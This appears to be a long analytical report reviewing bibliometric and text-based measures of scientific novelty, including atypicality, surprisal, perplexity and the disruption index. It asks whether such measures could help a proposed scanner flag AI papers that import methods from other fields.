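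Shi and Evans applied the method to nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. To check the model, they gave it pairs of combinations of the same size, one from a real paper published the following year and one generated at random. With keywords, the model gave the real combination the higher probability 98% of the time in biomedicine and 97% in physics. With journals, the figures were 99% and 88%. But real combinations are easy to tell from random ones, and Shi and Evans acknowledge that the test does not measure how well the model predicts all the papers that will appear.

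Content and context novelty had almost no correlation, below 0.001 in biomedicine and 0.03 in physics. For example, a 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for context novelty, since it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th percentile for content novelty. A scanner for ideas imported from other fields should probably use the context score, with the content score as a secondary check.

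Because the model uses only data from earlier years, surprisal can be calculated as soon as a paper appears. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) defines a related score, prescience, as the fall in a paper's surprisal over the two years after publication. High prescience identifies combinations that were unusual at first and later became normal, but it can't be calculated until those two years have passed.

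### The same paper ten years later

Suppose somebody publishes a paper with the same reference list ten years later, when machine learning researchers cite physics much more often. They now cite the two kinds of journal together 160 times a year, compared with an expected 100, and the standard deviation is still 10. The physics journal's theme probabilities have changed to 0.40 and 0.60.

| Score | Original paper | Ten years later |
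|---|---|---|
| Atypicality, 10th-percentile z | −3 | 6 |
| Atypicality, median z | 40 | 40 |
| First-time combinations | 0 | 0 |
| Rao–Stirling diversity | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Surprisal, cited journals | 1.97 | 0.89 |

The later paper is no longer atypical and is much less surprising, yet it is just as interdisciplinary. (An updated table of distances might lower the 0.29 a little.)

In real data too, combinations that span disciplines are often not rare. Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1% of interdisciplinary journal pairs in the 1990s had a z below zero. The randomised networks mix citations across the whole of science, so a machine learning journal is nearly as likely to be paired with a dentistry journal as with a statistics journal of the same size. Any two fields with regular contact will easily exceed that baseline. First-time combinations were even scarcer, with Wang and colleagues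 finding that fewer than 8% of interdisciplinary pairs were new, although about 96% of new pairs were interdisciplinary. A scanner that flagged every interdisciplinary paper would mostly flag familiar combinations.

Fontana and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from 230,854 physics articles. Atypicality was highly correlated with the standard measures of interdisciplinarity, and they argue that it fails to distinguish novelty from interdisciplinarity. Both results can be right. Uzzi and colleagues also found that interdisciplinary pairs have lower z scores than pairs within a discipline, so ranking papers by atypicality will tend to put interdisciplinary ones near the top, even though most of their pairs score above zero. The physics study also compared subfields within a single discipline, where the baseline for chance is different.

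The novelty measures also disagree with each other. Fontana and colleagues found that atypicality and first-time combinations picked out different sets of papers. Pelletier and Wirtz ran several measures on about 1.5 million biomedical papers and found little correlation between them. They warn that researchers can choose whichever measure gives the result they want. A scanner's designer could do the same when looking for past successes to justify the scanner, so the designer should choose the measure before looking at the outcomes.

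### Scores based on text

Some newer measures use the text of papers instead of journal names. Pelletier and Wirtz describe one by Shibayama and colleagues from 2021. It turns the title or abstract of each cited work into a list of 200 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two references is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, and the citing paper's score is a chosen percentile of the distances between all pairs of its references. The method can distinguish two very different papers from the same journal, but it needs a title or abstract for every cited work.

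In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured unusualness from a paper's text instead of its references, using perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is high when those probabilities are low on average. They computed it for the abstracts of more than two million papers with five open models, using each model only on papers published after its training data ended. The models ranked papers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.93. Replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's score by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the ideas.

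Researchers can compute perplexity as soon as an abstract is posted, including for preprints and conference papers. But a high score does not show whether the surprise comes from a distant field, and authors leave many of their smaller borrowings out of their abstracts. Testing the measure on papers from 2005 would require a language model trained only on text from before 2005.

### Problems with AI papers

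The studies of journal pairs depend on a database that covers the works a paper cites. This worked for most of science in 2001, but Wang and colleagues still had to leave out 123,414 of 785,324 articles (16%) because those articles cited fewer than two journals in the database. The share left out would probably be higher for AI papers, since AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and often cite preprints.

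The missing references would also distort the scores. In the invented paper, the four physics references are to established journals, so the database would include them. If the 16 machine learning references were to conferences and preprints that the database did not cover, they would all be missing. The paper's Rao–Stirling diversity would then drop from 0.29 to zero, making it look like an ordinary physics paper, and a scanner could miss the kind of paper it is meant to find.

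Adding conferences to the database fixes this, and Shi and Evans already count them alongside journals. But the big AI conferences cover many subjects. NeurIPS, one of the largest, publishes work on image recognition, optimisation theory and the brain, so a citation to it gives little idea of the cited paper's subject. Fontana and colleagues illustrate the problem with the journal *Science*. Once a paper has cited any article in *Science* together with one in the economics journal *Research Policy*, no later pairing of the two journals counts as new, whatever the articles are about. Physicists and neural network researchers have cited each other since the 1980s, so the pairing of a major physics journal with a major AI conference was almost certainly old by 2015, when the first diffusion paper appeared.

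Preprint servers are broader still. A database that records the server as the venue will treat a preprint about galaxies and one about chatbots as having the same source. Many AI papers also exist as both a preprint and a conference paper, and a database that fails to match the two will split their citations. A scanner could classify cited works by topic instead, but topic labels can be poor, as with the research on web search that supposedly drew on computational mechanics. Measuring content novelty also depends on labels. Shi and Evans used keyword systems built for medicine, physics and patents, and a scanner for imports would need one that covers AI and all the source fields.

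Scientists also choose their references partly for tactical reasons. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in 500% more intensively than dissimilar ones. Inventors, whose patents do not go through peer review, show no such preference. Shi and Evans think that scientists do this to seem relevant to reviewers and readers. A physicist who submits a paper to an AI conference therefore has good reason to cite many AI papers and few physics papers, which would make a real import from physics look conventional. If funders or scanners began to reward unusual combinations, conventional work could instead be made to look unusual, because adding an unusual reference is easy.

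## Do unusual combinations attract more citations?

Unusual combinations usually attract more citations, but the size of the advantage depends on the field, the measure and the definition of a hit paper (one in the top share of citations for its year or field). The large studies report advantages ranging from almost none to five times the average hit rate. The biggest advantages appear in very small groups of papers.

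### Conventional papers with a few unusual pairs

Uzzi and colleagues sorted papers into four groups using the two numbers in their atypicality score. They called a paper conventional if its median z was in the upper half of all papers' medians, and they called it novel if its 10th-percentile z was below zero, which means that at least about a tenth of its journal pairs were rarer than chance would predict. Then they looked at which papers reached the top 5% by citations within eight years. These are the hits per 100 papers published between 1990 and 2000:

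| | More conventional half | Less conventional half |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of pairs unusual | 9.11 | 5.33 |
| Fewer unusual pairs | 5.82 | 2.05 |

A random paper has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, so papers in the best group became hits nearly twice as often as average. These papers were conventional overall, and the hit rate peaked among papers more conventional than 85% to 95% of the rest, with or without some unusual pairs. Uzzi and colleagues compare this to Darwin opening *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds, which his readers already knew about.

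But only 6.7% of papers were in the best group, and they accounted for about 12% of the hits. Conventional papers with few unusual pairs made up 44% of all papers and about half of the hits. Unusual pairs alone were a weak sign of success. Taking conventional and unconventional papers together, about 6% of those with unusual pairs were hits, compared with 4% or 5% of the rest.

Papers with unusual pairs did better at every level of conventionality, whether they had one author, two authors, or more. Uzzi and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of these three groups because team size could have explained the pattern. Large teams attract more citations, and half of the papers with three or more authors had unusual pairs, compared with 36% of papers by a single author.

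### Differences between fields

Uzzi and colleagues describe the pattern as nearly universal. In 2014 Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans, who map science using citation data, repeated the analysis with another database and a simpler formula. *International Research Collaboration* (Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee, 2018) reports that Boyack and Klavans closely reproduced the main result but found that it varied by discipline.

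*Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) reports that conventional papers with some unusual pairs had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of the 243 fields in the original study. That is still far more than the 25% expected if each of the four groups were equally likely to come first. Boyack and Klavans also found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. Because such journals publish on every subject, some of those pairs may not have mixed distant subjects.

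The original study's regressions controlled for field by giving each field its own average hit rate, so the result can't arise just because unusual pairs are more common in heavily cited fields. But this doesn't change the z scores, which depend on randomised networks made by swapping citations across all of science. Bradley and colleagues show how unrealistic those swaps are. Their applied physics papers from 1985 contained one reference to genetics before swapping and 1,496 after one round of random swapping with the whole database.

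Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for applied physics, immunology and metabolism, swapping citations only within each discipline. In immunology, 28.6% of journal pairs switched between usual and unusual. The link with citations changed too. Among papers from 1995, with hits defined as the top 1%, conventional papers with few unusual pairs had the highest hit rate in immunology and metabolism, while in applied physics it was less conventional papers with unusual pairs.

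Even these results depended on the year and the threshold. When hits were defined as the top 10%, the less conventional group led in applied physics in 1995, with a hit rate of 12.3%. In 1985 and 2005, the conventional papers with unusual pairs led, with 13.2% and 11.4%. None of these rates would help a scanner much, since 10% of all papers are hits by this definition.

A scanner for cross-field imports has to detect what is unusual for an AI paper, so its baseline should be field-specific, like the one Bradley and colleagues used. Uzzi and colleagues found the near-doubling with a baseline drawn from across all fields. Someone would have to repeat the analysis on AI papers with a field-specific baseline to find out whether any of the advantage remains.

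### Surprising keywords and sources

Shi and Evans found larger effects with surprisal. They ranked papers published up to 2000 by how improbable their keywords and cited journals were, divided them into 30 equal groups, and counted the hits in each group, meaning papers in the top 10% by citations for their year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising sources were four times as likely. Papers that were extreme on both measures were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them were hits. For example, a 1985 paper that introduced Fura-2, a glowing compound that binds to calcium, was in the 99th percentile on both measures and has more than 16,000 citations.

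Very few papers score this high on both measures. Shi and Evans divided papers into a 30-by-30 grid by the two scores. The scores are almost uncorrelated, so each of the 900 cells should hold about 0.1% of papers. If the top cell has a hit rate of 50%, it contains only about half a percent of all hits. A scanner that flagged only these papers would be right unusually often but would miss nearly all hits.

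The fivefold figure may also overstate the effect of surprise itself. Shi and Evans compared each biomedical paper with all others from its year, regardless of specialty. If surprising papers are concentrated in heavily cited specialties, part of their advantage comes from the specialty. Longer reference lists, which tend to raise surprisal, may also contribute. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, found that papers with longer reference lists were more likely to reach the top 10%, at least in *Nature Communications*. However, Shi and Evans report that their model predicted hits better than baseline models that used other information available before publication.

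Survivorship bias is harder to deal with, since the data include only papers that passed peer review. Suppose scientists submit 100 conventional and 100 unusual manuscripts, and ten in each group would become hits if published. Reviewers accept 80 of the conventional ones but only 40 of the unusual ones, including all ten future hits in each group. The published conventional papers then have a hit rate of 12.5% and the unusual ones 25%, although the manuscripts were equally promising. Shi and Evans expect that the advantage they found depends on reviewers' scepticism of novel work. AI researchers often post preprints before review, so a scanner reading those would see manuscripts that reviewers later reject, and its flags might be right less often than the published figures suggest.

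The effect was weaker for patents. The most surprising ones were only about twice as likely as a random patent to be hits, and unusual sources were a weaker predictor of hits than they were for papers. Shi and Evans attribute this to weaker boundaries between fields in technology. AI research has peer review, but much of it is engineering and it routinely borrows from statistics, so the patent results may be as good a guide to AI as the biomedicine results.

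### Researchers who publish outside their field

Shi and Evans also looked at where authors had published before. Their measure of "expedition novelty" is the average distance between the journals and conferences in a team's publication history and the one that published the new paper. Physicists presenting at an AI conference for the first time would score high. So would biologists publishing in an economics journal, even if their reference list looked like that of any other economics paper.

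Shi and Evans found that biomedical papers with the highest expedition novelty were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited. The likelihood also rose with the variety of fields in each author's career and with the variety within the team, but more slowly. Expedition novelty was associated with more highly cited papers even when the other two measures were low, which suggests that moving into a distant field matters more than having a mixed team. The link was stronger in physics but not statistically significant in patents.

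This measure may suit a scanner better than reference lists do. A physicist can make a reference list look conventional to please reviewers, but would find it much harder to disguise a record of 20 papers in physics journals. The record also predates the new paper, so a scanner wouldn't need to wait for citations.

It has several weaknesses, though:

- It follows people rather than ideas, so it would miss an AI researcher who finds a useful method in a physics journal.
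- Averaging can hide the one physicist in a team of machine learning specialists.
- A physicist who moved into AI ten years ago may still score high, because the old papers stay on the record.
- Doctoral students may have no record at all, and databases often confuse people who share a name.
- The score needs to know the new paper's audience. For a preprint, a scanner would have to guess it from the subject section where the author posted it.

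John Hopfield, a physicist, published his 1982 paper on neural networks in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. That journal covers every science, so the distance between it and his record would have meant little.

A paper that crosses fields may also attract citations because it reaches two audiences, whatever the quality of its idea. Wagner and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why papers by international teams attract more citations than others. They expected these teams to combine sources in more novel ways, but in about 850,000 papers from 2005 the combinations were more conventional. They think authors from several countries may have a larger community of people who might cite them. This explanation is uncertain even for international teams, because Zhao and colleagues found that international papers attracted fewer citations once they adjusted for team size,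 reputation and other factors. But if physicists and AI researchers both cite a paper because they know its authors, the extra citations don't help a scanner judge what the method can do.

### The distance between disciplines

*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) examined 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that cited work from more than one of 554 subdisciplines. They measured the distance between subdisciplines on a map that places similar journals close together. For each pair, they compared the citations of papers that drew on both subdisciplines with the average for papers that drew on each one. This adjusts for some disciplines citing far more than others.

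Papers combining the closest tenth of subdiscipline pairs collected 26% more citations than expected, and those combining the most distant tenth collected 72% more. In about 70% of cases, the papers beat the citation averages of both subdisciplines. They beat neither average in only 3.3% of cases.

However, the result mixes distance with variety, the number of disciplines a paper draws on. The comparison counts a paper once for each ordered pair of subdisciplines it cites, so a paper citing two counts twice and a paper citing 20 counts 380 times. Very broad papers therefore dominate the averages. Larivière and colleagues show separately that broader papers tend to receive more citations. Papers citing a single subdiscipline received 34% fewer citations than the average for their own subdiscipline, those citing four were about average, and those citing five or more were above average. The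 data also include review articles, which tend to have long reference lists and many citations.

A few extreme cases raise the averages further. Papers that cited research on both child abuse and leukaemia received 27.5 times as many citations as expected, perhaps because a few huge surveys of world health cite research on nearly every topic. The median is less sensitive to such cases, and it hardly changed across the four most distant groups, from 1.48 to 1.50 times the expected number. Pairing moderately distant disciplines rather than nearby ones was associated with more citations, but greater distance made little difference to the typical pair.

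In computer science, which Larivière and colleagues group with electrical engineering, the relative citation rate rose from 1.25 for the closest pairs to 2.42 in the sixth of the ten distance groups, fell over the next three, and was 2.46 for the most distant pairs. The field also had an above-average share of pairs in which both sides did worse than expected (7.3%). These figures may not describe AI well, because the database covers conference papers poorly.

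Earlier researchers had mostly found smaller or negative effects, and Larivière and colleagues review several of these studies. One group found that interdisciplinary papers from two British universities attracted no more citations than average. Another found that, in the natural sciences and medicine, papers in journals assigned to several disciplines attracted fewer citations than those in single-discipline journals. In a 2010 study, Larivière and Yves Gingras found a roughly inverted-U relationship, in which papers with very few or very many references outside their own discipline attracted the fewest citations. The effect varied by field, and in biomedical research, papers that were more interdisciplinary attracted fewer citations.

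*Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* separately measures the variety, balance and distance of the disciplines a paper draws on. Across four fields, papers drawing on more disciplines attracted more citations, while papers with more evenly balanced or more distant disciplines attracted fewer. Each relationship was curved, so even variety stopped helping beyond some point. Separating these measures may explain part of the disagreement with Larivière and colleagues. Distance looks beneficial when broad papers count hundreds of times, but much less so when researchers compare papers of similar breadth. The negative result for distance is discouraging for a scanner that is supposed to look for distant sources.

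The citation reward for interdisciplinary work also differs between disciplines when measured across researchers' careers. In *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*, Unger, Erhard and colleagues (2022) tracked 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists who had finished doctorates at American universities between 2008 and 2012. Physicists who did more interdisciplinary work tended to receive more citations, while psychologists who did so tended to receive fewer. Novel combinations were associated with more citations in both groups. Unger and colleagues suggest that physics has a shared mathematical core that helps it absorb outside ideas, whereas psychologists often need to show that they belong to a particular school of thought. Machine learning researchers also share a mathematical language and standard tests, so AI may be closer to physics.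 The sample excluded anyone who published fewer than two articles after the dissertation, so people whose risky projects failed may be missing.

### New methods and new results

AI mostly imports methods from other fields, and new methods may attract citations differently from new results. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to identify whether the introductions of 15,322 *Nature Communications* papers claimed a new theory, method or result. About 61% claimed only a new result, and 37% claimed all three.

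Papers that claimed only a new result received about 19% more citations over five years than papers that claimed all three, after allowing for team size, reputation, field and other factors. Their odds of reaching the top 1% for their field and year were 43% higher. Grading a scanner on citations might therefore bias it toward striking findings over new techniques.

The classification looks doubtful, however. The model labelled only one paper in the sample as offering just a new method, which is hard to believe of a journal that covers all the sciences. Zhao and colleagues checked the model against human labels for only 50 papers. The model may have labelled many papers that mainly offered a method as also offering a new theory and a new result. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about methods.

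### Combinations that later become normal

Many unusual combinations remain unusual because nobody finds a use for them. Prescience, the fall in a paper's surprisal over the two years after publication, identifies combinations that other researchers took up. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* reports that prescience is more closely related than surprisal to a paper's chance of reaching the top 10% by citations. This holds for keywords and for cited sources, and the difference is greatest among the most prescient papers.

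The paper attributes impact to anticipating where a field will go, rather than to being unusual. But some of the relationship probably comes from how prescience is measured. When many researchers follow up a paper, they cite it and reuse its combination of ideas, which makes that combination less surprising. Prescience and citations would then rise together even if the original researchers had anticipated nothing and were copied only because they were famous.

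Hindsight can also distort retrospective tests, which try a forecasting method on a period whose outcome is already known. The main analysis uses keywords that authors chose before publication, but some databases assign topics to old papers using a classification drawn up later. By then, an unusual combination may have become a recognised subject with its own label, so a scanner tested on those labels would have information that wasn't available when the papers were published.

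A scanner could still use prescience as a second check. It could flag papers by surprisal, score them again two years later, and drop those whose combinations were still rare. This would shorten the reading list but would probably have dropped the 2015 diffusion paper, because the method produced no competitive images until 2020.

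## Do the measures pick out what experts call breakthroughs?

Scores for unusual combinations are poor at picking out breakthroughs. Papers with the most unusual references tend to score low on the disruption index, the main statistical measure of a breakthrough. Even the better recent scores are only slightly more accurate than chance at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes or that experts singled out as novel.

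Citation counts alone can't show whether a paper is a breakthrough, because papers that aren't breakthroughs can also be heavily cited. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which gave biologists a new theory of how living things copy their genes, is very highly cited. So is the 2001 paper with the first draft of the human genome, which was an enormous extension of work biologists already accepted.

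### The disruption index

The disruption index scores whether later papers cite a work without also citing the works it built on. A paper that replaces earlier work should take over its citations. Biologists who cite the double helix, for instance, seldom also cite the mistaken triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed the same year. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, give the formula as

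D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite only its references. If these counts are 60, 20 and 120, the paper's score is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. The DNA paper scores 0.96 and the genome paper −0.005.

A paper has no score on the day it comes out, because all three numbers are zero, and its later score can keep changing for years. Researchers often stop counting after five years, which may be too soon. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) describes a dispute over whether large teams produce less disruptive work. Large teams looked more disruptive with a five-year window, but less disruptive when the window reached about ten years. A scanner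 could therefore use the index, like citation counts, only to grade flags it raised years earlier.

The index also depends heavily on a paper's most-cited reference. Lin and colleagues found that this one work typically collects about 40% of all the citations to the paper's reference list. A paper has to surpass that work to score well, and only about 1% of papers with ten or more citations do. This is a problem in AI, where nearly everyone cites the same few standard works. If a paper cites a method that 100,000 later papers also cite, and collects 5,000 citations of its own, its score can't exceed 5,000 / 105,000, or about 0.05, even if it founded a new branch of the field.

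The index seems to match experts' judgments of famous papers. In a 2019 survey, 20 scientists from five countries made 190 nominations of papers that had either disrupted their fields or developed existing work. A randomly chosen disruptive nomination had an 83% chance of scoring higher on the index than a developmental one, compared with 50% for a random guess. But this was a much easier test than picking out a breakthrough among thousands of ordinary papers, because the scientists chose well-known examples of two opposite kinds, using definitions and sample papers that the researchers gave them.

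### Missing references

In the best-known use of the index, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded in 2023 that both had become less disruptive over six decades (University of Minnesota, *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*). Other researchers have since disputed this, and some of their objections concern the index itself.

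Missing data can inflate the scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Older records lack references more often, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued this in a comment in *Nature* on 12 August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university that led the work, almost the entire decline in disruptiveness disappears once they correct the errors.

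Park, Leahey and Funk replied the same day. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that they still found a large decline using their critics' data and statistical model. They also found that a fifth of the works in those data were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books rather than research, and so had no references that could be missing. Both universities are defending their own staff, and the size of the decline remains in dispute.

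Petersen and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer over time, and the more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that later papers citing it will also cite one of those works. This lowers the paper's score regardless of its content, so scores from different decades are hard to compare.

These faults would affect any test that used the index, even though a scanner's designer doesn't need to know whether science is slowing down. AI papers are especially likely to be mismeasured because databases often miss conference papers and preprints. An AI paper with half its references missing will tend to look more disruptive than it is. A fair test would compare papers that share a field and year and have similar numbers of recorded references.

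### Recombination and displacement

The recombination view, one of two broad views of where breakthroughs come from, is that new ideas are mostly new combinations of old ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation this way in the 1930s, and Martin Weitzman modeled it mathematically in 1998. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If this view is right, looking for unusual combinations is a sensible way for a scanner to find breakthroughs.

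On the displacement view, which owes most to the historian Thomas Kuhn, science advances when a better answer to a question replaces the accepted one. Finding a better answer usually takes deep knowledge of one field and of where its theories fail. Li, Lin and Wu give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science. It had seven references, all to mainstream mathematics and logic, so it would have scored as thoroughly conventional on a measure of atypicality.

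A defender of recombination could reply that reference lists omit many sources of ideas. Turing based his imaginary machine on a person doing sums with pencil and paper, which needs no citation. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, mention interviews in which researchers traced the ideas in their landmark papers to practical problems and talks with colleagues. They had cited earlier literature mainly to put the ideas in context. These researchers all worked in bibliometrics, so other fields may differ.

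Supporters of displacement argue that recombination can't explain why breakthroughs are rare, because the number of papers, and so of possible combinations, has grown enormously and breakthroughs have not kept pace. But part of the evidence that breakthroughs have lagged is the disputed decline in the disruption index.

To test the two views, Li, Lin and Wu calculated atypicality and disruption for 41 million articles published between 1965 and 2024. The more atypical a paper's references were, the less disruptive it tended to be. This held across fields, periods and team sizes. It also held when they replaced journal pairs with the distance between the two most dissimilar fields in the reference list.

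They then compared the preprint and journal versions of 3,382 papers, each version with its own citations. When the references became more atypical between versions, disruption tended to drop. The pattern therefore can't be explained just by some scientists preferring unusual references and others preferring disruptive projects.

But it doesn't rule out the effect of longer reference lists. In the example they give, a paper on stock prices went from 18 references to 33. Extra references lower the disruption score, for the reason Petersen and colleagues describe, and also give a paper more chances to cite work from a distant field. List length could therefore explain some of the negative correlation, both in the full data and in the pairs.

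Li, Lin and Wu's explanation for the correlation is that disruptive papers replace a dominant idea within a topic, while atypical papers extend one to distant topics. Of about 49,000 highly disruptive and well-cited papers, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% for fields drawn at random. But that baseline is very low, because nearly all researchers cite mostly within their own field. The effect is smaller in a fairer comparison among papers with positive disruption scores, where a ten-percentile rise in disruption was associated with a rise of only about half a percentile in topic similarity, after adjusting for field, age and citations.

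The evidence on atypical papers is partly circular. Among 54,612 papers with at least 500 citations, the more atypical a paper was, the further its most-cited reference was from its other references. But a paper counts as atypical because its references are far apart, so a pattern like this is almost guaranteed.

One of the most disruptive papers in the expert survey took its idea from another field. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues at IBM published simulated annealing, which borrows from the physics of slowly cooling metals to solve problems such as arranging the parts of a computer chip. The paper scores 0.29. Its most-cited reference is a 1953 paper on simulating the behaviour of matter, which the new method hardly replaced because the two address different questions. Diffusion models also fit both views, since they imported an idea from physics and later displaced generative adversarial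 networks.

Results also depend on how a study defines "unusual". Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, compared the full text of 105,082 papers and found that those least like any earlier work were more likely to be disruptive. Papers on fast-changing subjects were more likely to be highly cited. This doesn't contradict the finding about atypical references, because a paper can be unlike anything before it without citing distant fields, as Turing's was. Wu's results suggest that a scanner should compare texts as well as reference lists.

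### Danger without displacement

An advance can be dangerous without displacing anything. The team that used the Evo model to write new viruses extended language models from text to DNA, which didn't stop people from using them for text. Many capabilities on official lists of dangerous ones, such as finding software flaws or giving weapons advice, could also come from applying a general method to a new task. Such work would probably score near or below zero on the disruption index.

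Displacement also matters because replacing an old general method with a better one, as the Transformer replaced the LSTM, makes many abilities easier to develop at once, including harmful ones. Someone testing a scanner should therefore count flags on both kinds of advance as successes. A test that counted only disruptive papers would treat a flag on a dangerous new application as a false alarm.

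If atypical papers do carry established ideas into distant topics, they are close to what a scanner is meant to find, so the negative correlation is less discouraging than it first appears. However, Li, Lin and Wu acknowledge that they can't yet tell in general which reference supplied the idea and which supplied the application. A paper that uses neural networks to date pottery and one that uses physics to improve neural networks could get the same atypicality score, but only the second brings an idea into AI from another field.

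### Nobel Prizes

Prizes offer a test that doesn't depend on citation patterns. Fontana and colleagues also compared atypicality and first-time combinations in their physics articles with lists of papers related to Nobel Prizes and of milestones chosen by the American Physical Society. The articles appeared in eight of the society's journals between 1985 and 2005. According to Li, Lin and Wu's summary, neither measure was strongly linked to recognised breakthroughs.

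In biomedicine, Shi and Evans found that papers that won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine had unusually surprising keywords, but the journals they cited were less surprising than average. All of these papers were among the 10% most cited. So the context score, which did best at predicting citations and seemed best suited to finding imports, would have ranked the typical prize-winning paper below an average one.

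Shi and Evans argue that prizes may undervalue work that crosses disciplinary borders because disciplinary communities award them, whereas anyone who finds a paper useful can cite it. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018), in *A Nobel opportunity for interdisciplinarity*, make a similar argument about the Nobel Prize, which they say reinforces the traditional division of science even as research becomes more interdisciplinary. The prize data fit this explanation, but they also fit the displacement view that the greatest discoveries really do come from inside a field.

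Nobel Prizes are a poor standard for identifying breakthroughs in AI because there is no prize for computing and the wait can be very long. John Hopfield waited more than 40 years for his.

Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the older scores in *Beyond Pairwise Distance*. They score a biomedical paper's novelty by the length of the shortest route through all its subject terms, where terms that rarely appear together are far apart. In their example, two papers have four terms each, and the average distance between terms is 3 in both. In the first paper, some terms lie close together and link those farther apart, so the route is only 5 long. In the second, every term is 3 from every other, so the route is 9 long and the paper counts as more novel.

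The test of the score used two sets of matched pairs, in which both papers came from the same year, journal and subfield. In 8,902 pairs, experts at F1000Prime, a service that recommended biomedical papers, had tagged one paper for novelty. In 172 pairs, one paper had won a Nobel Prize. The table gives the chance that each score ranks the tagged or prize-winning paper above a paper from the comparison group. The distances between terms are the same throughout.

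| Score | Novel according to experts | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Average distance | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| 90th-percentile distance | 52.2% | 49.1% |

The two older ways of combining distances performed close to chance. The route did better, but part of its advantage may come from length, because a route through more terms is usually longer and Xiang and colleagues did not match papers by number of terms. In a further test on 142 Nobel pairs, with extra adjustments, counting new combinations of phrases in the text did best, at 66.5%, compared with 61.1% for the best version of the route. Prize-winning papers often introduce a new concept that a fixed list of subject terms does not yet include.

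Even 61% would be little use to a scanner. Suppose the scores of novel and ordinary papers follow bell curves with the same spread. Flagging the top 2% of papers would then catch about 5% of the novel ones, about 2.4 times as many as flagging at random. If 0.2% of all papers are novel, only about one flagged paper in 200 would be novel. In practice, a scanner wouldn't have to choose between papers from the same journal and subfield, so it might do somewhat better.

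### Expert recommendations

Bornmann and colleagues tested two of the older scores on papers published between 2013 and 2015 that F1000Prime's experts had recommended. The experts could tag papers with labels such as "new finding", "novel drug target" or "confirmation". A version of atypicality mostly agreed with the tags, but the effects were modest: a paper one standard deviation more atypical than another received, on average, 7.47% more "new finding" tags. The score based on first-time combinations agreed with only some of the tags, and the researchers question whether it measures novelty at all.

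The most relevant tag for a scanner is "technical advance", which covers new techniques and new uses of existing ones. Shi and Evans found that surprising cited journals were most distinctively associated with this tag, along with "controversial" and "interesting hypothesis", while surprising keywords were associated with new findings and drug targets. This is some of the better evidence for using cited sources to look for imported methods, although a new use of an old technique need not come from another field.

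A later paper, *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances between Knowledge Units* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reported a less encouraging result. It combined three kinds of distance between subject terms: how often they appear together, how similar their meanings are, and how far apart they sit in the official classification. It then compared 874 *PLoS ONE* papers that had a novelty tag with similar papers that had none. The tagged papers averaged 0.138 and the others 0.135, a gap of about 3% of a standard deviation.

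The gap was wider for papers tagged "interesting hypothesis" (0.157 against 0.135), but it was not statistically significant for "technical advance". Atypicality did worse overall, and its association with "new finding" was in the opposite of the expected direction, contrary to what Bornmann and colleagues had found. The regressions also count each tagged paper five times, once for each of five random comparison groups, so the results are less certain than they look.

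Neither of the 2026 tests uses exactly the data a scanner would have had at the time. Librarians add new subject terms to old papers, so a paper from 2012 now carries a term that did not exist until 2020. The *PLoS ONE* test also used papers published up to 2019 to measure how often terms appear together, although it scored papers published between 2007 and 2015.

### What experts mean by "novel"

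Expert labels may themselves be unreliable. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) compared a range of automatic systems that judge novelty from text with ratings from ICLR, a leading AI conference that asked reviewers to score novelty in 2022 and 2023. They used the papers that reviewers agreed were most and least novel. Only one system tracked the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty.

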